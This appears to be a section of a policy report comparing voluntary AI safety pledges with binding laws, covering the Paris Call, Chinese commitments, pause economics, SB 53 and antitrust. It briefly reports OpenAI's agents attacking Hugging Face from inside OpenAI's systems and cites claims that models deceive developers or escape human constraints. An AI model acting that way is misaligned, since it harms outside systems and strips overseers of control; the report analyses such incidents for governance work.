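| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing and shared warnings | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

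Statements with many signers have committed them to little. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries backed the Paris summit's February 2025 statement, but the computer scientist Alistair Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, found nothing concrete in it about AI risks. The New Delhi commitments may help people whose languages developers neglect, but they have almost no bearing on weapons or loss of control.

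Governments also refuse to join voluntary agreements for opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain refused to sign the summit's statement in February 2025 partly because it was too vague and did not deal with national security. The United States also refused, and Vice President Vance warned against over-regulation. A stronger text might therefore have gained Britain's signature, but probably not America's.

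### The Paris Call

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted one of the companies, Sakana AI.

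The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. That promise would have been relevant in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own systems. But it can't apply to copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. For those copies, the signers only acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so it no longer refuses harmful requests.

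They also promised to support independent testing where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company that admits no evaluators today could argue that it need not change. The governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signers agreed to publish test results in a standard format. None of these promises has a deadline.

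Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signers had not agreed on shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The Call reached several countries that the White House accord did not, but the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either.

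### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers were largely absent from the Seoul commitments too, though perhaps not for lack of interest. The drafters had approached them before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed at the time. MLex reported that 01.AI joined the following February.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, made their own AI Safety Commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance. According to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, they promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research. These promises resemble those Western companies had made in Seoul, so the two groups could use their existing promises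 as a starting point if they wanted a common text.

The body that announced the commitments is a think tank under China's industry ministry, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes as central to corporate safety pledges. A Chinese company that ignored the commitments might worry about its standing with the ministry. The commitments may therefore carry more official pressure than a pledge to the White House, although there is no legal penalty for breaking either.

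There is little evidence of compliance. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other companies reportedly published accounts of how they had carried out the commitments, but these were self-reports. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signer of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it noted that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. It also counted DeepSeek's absence from a second round of Chinese commitments in 2025 as a bad sign. A critic of the article objected that the second document was only a plan for future work. If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence.

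Z.ai's conduct has been mixed. Its founder, Jie Tang, was among the first to sign the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in which more than 300 prominent people asked governments for international limits on AI. But when the safety group SaferAI gave the company's open-weight GLM-5.2 model tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, the model refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai was more careful in August 2026 with the model's successor, GLM-5.3, at first giving access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, it had released the weights of GLM-5.3 too.

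Chinese law already requires companies to register public chatbots and image generators, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. But registration mainly concerns what the systems produce. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still concentrated on information security and political content, and that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. If so, Chinese companies may do little about catastrophic risks until their government asks them to.

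China's government began to sound more concerned in November 2026. Its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it suggests that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly.

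### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have said more to each other about AI than they have put in writing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to accounts published by both governments. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

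The claims about the next summit, in Shenzhen in November 2026, are harder to verify. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

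The two governments might disagree about what an unwritten understanding required, so neither could show that the other had broken it. The incident channel is more concrete, and it doesn't require either country to slow its AI development. If an American or Chinese AI agent accidentally attacked the other country's computers, a quick explanation could keep that country from treating the attack as an act of war.

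### How much time the leaders can buy

If the leading developers stopped improving their models while everyone else continued, the value of their restraint would depend on how far behind the others were. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score on a general index as a closed model released 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

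If the leaders pause and the followers keep up their present pace, the followers will reach the leaders' current level in about three months and then overtake them. A pause therefore delays the next dangerous ability by the length of the pause or the length of the gap, whichever is shorter. A year-long pause would delay it by only about three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity.

This calculation assumes that the followers don't need the leaders, which is doubtful. Followers read the leaders' research and practice distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters later reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap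 had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Followers with nothing left to copy may slow down. Suppose they close the gap at their usual pace, then advance at only a fraction, s, of the speed at which the leaders would have continued. If the gap is L months and the leaders would have reached the dangerous ability in x months, a long enough pause delays it by

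L + x(1/s − 1) months.

The table assumes that the leaders were six months away from the dangerous ability.

| Followers' speed once they catch up | Delay with a 3-month gap | Delay with a 6.5-month gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As fast as the leaders would have gone | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Two-thirds as fast | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| Half as fast | 9 months | 12.5 months |

If the followers were three months behind, they would have to slow to 40 per cent of the leaders' speed to give Amodei even one of the extra years he hoped for. They might slow further if they also feared the technology, or if their governments joined the pause. But they might instead speed up to overtake the leaders during the pause.

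The size of the gap is uncertain. Companies may have stronger private models, as Raschka notes, so their lead could be longer than it appears. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot easily train their models to pass. In cybersecurity, however, the lead seems to have shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven for more recent models.

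These figures also assume that all the leading closed developers stop. If only Anthropic stopped, the relevant gap would be its lead over OpenAI or Google, which may be a matter of weeks. An American company that ignores a pause can therefore undo it sooner than a Chinese company can.

Unlike a pause, withholding a finished model gives defenders time only until someone else releases an equivalent. They can use even a few months to find and fix flaws in important software, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Anthropic's withheld Mythos model moot. Defenders must also get the fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A few months would help much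 less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better ventilation take longer to deploy than a software update.

### The nuclear test moratorium

Rival powers have held back from a dangerous technology without a treaty before. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went on testing until the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban were about to begin in Geneva. After two more Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon for almost 34 months.

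No agreement obliged the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to continue their moratorium on nuclear tests. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France had never joined the moratorium, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The moratorium lasted another year and a half after the first French test, but the French programme gave the Soviet government a justification when it announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing.

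The Soviet Union resumed testing two days later. Its scientists had prepared a large series of tests during the talks, and in October they exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. The United States had resumed underground tests by mid-September. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year, so the moratorium had not created even a habit of restraint.

The episode shows that rivals can restrain themselves for years without a legal duty, much longer than any AI developer has tried. But they stopped only the tests, and their laboratories kept designing weapons, much as Anthropic's researchers kept working while the company delayed a training run. When the pause ended, the side that had prepared in secret gained an advantage, and the others had only two days' notice, which left them no time to respond.

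France was also a much weaker competitor than the AI developers now trailing the leaders. It tested its first bomb almost 15 years after the United States, so the two leading powers could tolerate its tests without fearing for their position. An AI developer three months behind could take the lead during a pause of ordinary length. Violations are also easier to hide in AI than in atmospheric nuclear testing, where other countries can detect a large explosion from the traces it leaves.

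In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the original three kept to the ban.

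The negotiators succeeded by starting with what each side could see for itself. The closest equivalent in AI may be the release of model weights, which happens in public. If American and Chinese developers promised not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of hacking or biological ability, anyone could download a suspect model and test it. It would be too late to recall the model, but others would know who had broken the promise. Chinese developers would probably want something in return, because their best models are mostly open and they would be giving up more than their American rivals.

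## How binding rules compare, and what law does for cooperation

A law can cover a developer that would never sign a pledge. But a law can also require little, take effect late or go unenforced, so it has to pass the same four tests as a pledge.

### What now binds frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

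| Law | In force | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, plus registration with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
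| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Documentation for all models; testing, risk reduction and security for the most powerful | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. They may not mislead the public about those risks or punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

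Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes similar duties in New York and a new state office that can write further reporting rules. The Illinois fines match New York's, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of each audit within 30 days.

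The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign get more legal certainty and less paperwork, and the Commission takes their commitments into account if it fines them. Meta must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements, whereas a voluntary pledge with no law behind it doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign.

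Large companies face much higher maximum fines in Europe than in California. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million in Europe, while California's limit would still be $1 million per violation. If skipping a month of tests brought in $50 million, a company that cared only about money would skip them and pay California's fine.

The laws also reach companies based elsewhere. New York's covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. But a foreign company that publishes a model's weights and sells nothing in California faces little risk of enforcement there. Developers below the revenue threshold are also exempt from the duty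 to have a framework. The California legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### How much the laws ask

SB 53 requires each company to follow the safety framework it writes, but doesn't specify how safe a model must be. Each company still sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own precautions, as it did when frameworks were voluntary.

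In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Legislators had weakened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million and narrowing some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York likewise cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

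States therefore face much the same tradeoff that weakened the Kyoto Protocol. They do not need the consent of those they regulate, but companies can lobby against a bill and a governor can veto it.

There is a case for starting with modest rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that SB 53 gives lawmakers evidence they can use to write better laws later. Strict rules based on today's models might become outdated, as Anthropic's early safety levels did. But this argument holds only if companies must report what lawmakers need to know.

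### An attack that nobody had to report

The first serious test of that condition came in July 2026, with the attack on Hugging Face. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury, death or damage of more than $1 billion, and the attack caused no such harm.

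The fourth kind requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions arguable and the last the hardest to meet. They pointed out that the law requires a report only if the conditions are met, but officials might need that report to find out whether they are.

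At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Outsiders will struggle to find out, because the law keeps incident reports confidential and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

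The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, so here voluntary disclosure did more than the law. But it had limits. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the investigation, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that the inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

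Older, more general laws gave officials more power. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) made public in August, and California opened its own investigation. OpenAI can't set the terms of a subpoena the way it could limit what METR examined.

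### Whether companies obey

An earlier dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, as SB 53 requires. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level.

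OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, thought the wording was perfectly clear. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

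California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine has become public. Whatever the outcome, critics could now accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 they could only accuse it of breaking its word. However, making a vague promise legally binding does not make it more specific, and SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Companies therefore have a new reason to write their frameworks loosely.

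An earlier AI law in New York City had worse results. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote have had to commission a yearly audit for racial and sex bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 the required notice to applicants.

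These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covered only software that played a large enough part in the decision. Employers judged for themselves whether theirs did. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an outsider could not tell an employer that was breaking the law from one that the law did not cover. Zero scores in audits of the White House commitments are uncertain in a similar way. AI developers have discretion like the employers' when they decide whether an incident is "critical".

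Frontier developers are easier to monitor than thousands of employers, and governments are hiring people to do it. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) described the state's new AI accountability programme in February. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a similar unit in November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so it has had only a few months to enforce their duties. The evidence so far shows that a statute without active enforcement can achieve very little, but not how much these statutes will achieve with it.

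### Laws that slip

The EU's strict rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties on general-purpose models remained, but companies that had prepared on time for the high-risk rules gained nothing over those that had waited.

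American state AI laws face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those he considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the order relied on lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. But Congress could override both laws and California's SB 53 with a single statute, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law.

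Changing a statute takes a public vote or a court case, while Anthropic can weaken its scaling policy and publish the new version on the day the change takes effect. SB 53 enforces the promises a company makes in its framework, but it lets the company weaken them at any time. The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not require advance notice.

### After the Rana Plaza collapse

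The clothing industry allows an unusually close comparison between binding and company-led agreements. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 brands, mostly European, signed the binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety with international trade unions. A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

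The Accord and the Alliance both inspected factories, published the results and could make brands stop buying from factories that refused repairs. But the Accord was a contract that gave unions half the votes on its governing committee and let them take a brand to arbitration, then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the ruling. *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2018) treats this shared control as the main difference from the Alliance, which the companies governed without the unions as partners.

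In 2016 the unions used their rights to bring cases against two brands for failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help pay for them. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. Unions had no comparable way to enforce the Alliance's promises.

Despite their difference in legal force, both programmes reported by the end of 2018 that their factories had completed about nine-tenths of the required repairs. The comparison is imperfect because brands chose which programme to join, and some factories supplied brands in both, so each programme may have benefited from the other's inspections. Still, a company-led programme could apparently do a lot when a disaster was recent, repairs were measurable and buyers could take their orders elsewhere. The Alliance closed at the end of its five-year term, while the Accord's signers negotiated successor agreements that extended it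 to other countries. The Accord's clearest advantages were that it lasted and that it gave outsiders a remedy.

An AI developer could sign a similar contract with its embedded evaluators, its insurers or a public body.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

A contract still binds only those who sign it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 overcame this with trade restrictions. Members could not buy ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members and, later, could not sell the chemicals to them either. The restrictions also covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

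The earlier example with ten parties illustrates the effect. A party that exercises restraint loses 3.5 and brings every party, including itself, a benefit of 1, so joining means a net loss of 2.5. Suppose members stop trading with non-members, and a party loses 1 for each trading partner it no longer has.

If five of the other nine parties have joined, the tenth would lose 6.5 by joining: 2.5 plus its trade with the four outsiders. If it stayed out, it would lose only its trade with the five members, worth 5, so it doesn't join. If six have joined, it would lose 5.5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins, which makes joining even more attractive for the remaining three. Without the trade restriction, each party would prefer to free-ride however many others joined.

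Trade restrictions therefore create a tipping point, which the negotiators needed to get past. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than governing AI. A few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and the American government had calculated that cutting use of the chemicals would be worth the cost even if other countries did little. Nobody has an equally good substitute for a more capable AI model. But countries that make advanced chips or have large markets could give access to those chips or markets only to developers that accept inspection, much as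 Hassabis proposes for the American market. This would work less well against a country that makes its own chips.

### How promises become law

Voluntary promises and laws also help to create each other. After Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund report that these documents became a foundation for California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and gives inconsistent and insufficient reporting as the reason to make them compulsory.

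Legislators could therefore require what companies had already shown was possible. This also helps explain why the laws require little beyond what the leading companies were already doing. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. With a separate framework, a company can keep its more ambitious goals in a document that it does not intend to be legally enforceable.

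Governments can also make one company's promise legally binding. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's Attorney General made it sign a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The state could demand this because OpenAI needed its approval, so it could not have done the same with a company that needed nothing from it.

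Laws may come to cover outside evaluation, as they already cover safety frameworks. By early September, California's legislature had passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that in December, lawmakers there proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies.

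A more radical California bill, SB 27, would write pacing into law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and make developers wait before using new models for such research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but says he would not have a year earlier, because he would have feared that officials would implement it badly. The bill appeared on 7 December, one week after Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. If the trial works, legislators will find it harder to believe that a wait is impractical.

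The prospect of legislation also influences voluntary pledges. Companies make pledges partly to forestall laws, as the research on toxic chemicals suggested, and those pledges can persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. Whether a pledge prepares the way for a law or replaces it depends largely on what legislators do next.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The promise that would matter most may be illegal under competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, executives can face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

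An agreement among AI developers to delay new models looks like an agreement to limit output. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the leading companies would keep their positions with less effort. *Coordinated Pausing* identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle to its scheme for joint pauses.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price for contracts. Their professional society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, a form of the race to the bottom. The court rejected the argument and held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition by passing the Sherman Act.

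AI developers are in a somewhat different position because they could argue that a short pause to agree on common tests would improve their products. A court might then weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Agreements to share information about attacks or develop voluntary test standards carry much less legal risk than an agreement to cap capability, especially if outsiders help write the standards and any company can use them. No court has decided how competition law applies to a joint pause in AI development, so executives may be reluctant to join one.

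Companies that wanted to go ahead would have several ways to reduce the risk:

- They could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission said publicly that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A letter does not stop states or customers from suing.
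- They could register a joint research or standards project under federal laws that limit the damages they might owe. Those laws would not protect an agreement to restrict output.
- They could ask the president to approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this route for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it would have to accept that a slowdown served national defence.
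- Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements, with public supervision to prevent the companies from fixing prices or excluding smaller rivals.

The White House accord calls for its signers to meet regularly and develop standards, but a voluntary text can't change the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade. The companies would also need clearance outside the United States. EU competition law has a similar ban, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, although it exempts some agreements that benefit consumers.

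A company may still slow down alone and say publicly that it has done so, but the legal danger grows when rivals coordinate their decisions. Conditional pledges are the natural answer to a lack of trust, but a published offer to pause if named competitors also pause could look like an invitation to collude. Because no rival has signed Anthropic's Appendix A, it avoids some of this danger but is also a weaker commitment.

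A statute that limited every developer's pace would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. American courts also generally protect rivals who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so executives who cannot safely agree among themselves to slow down can still ask Congress together to slow them all.
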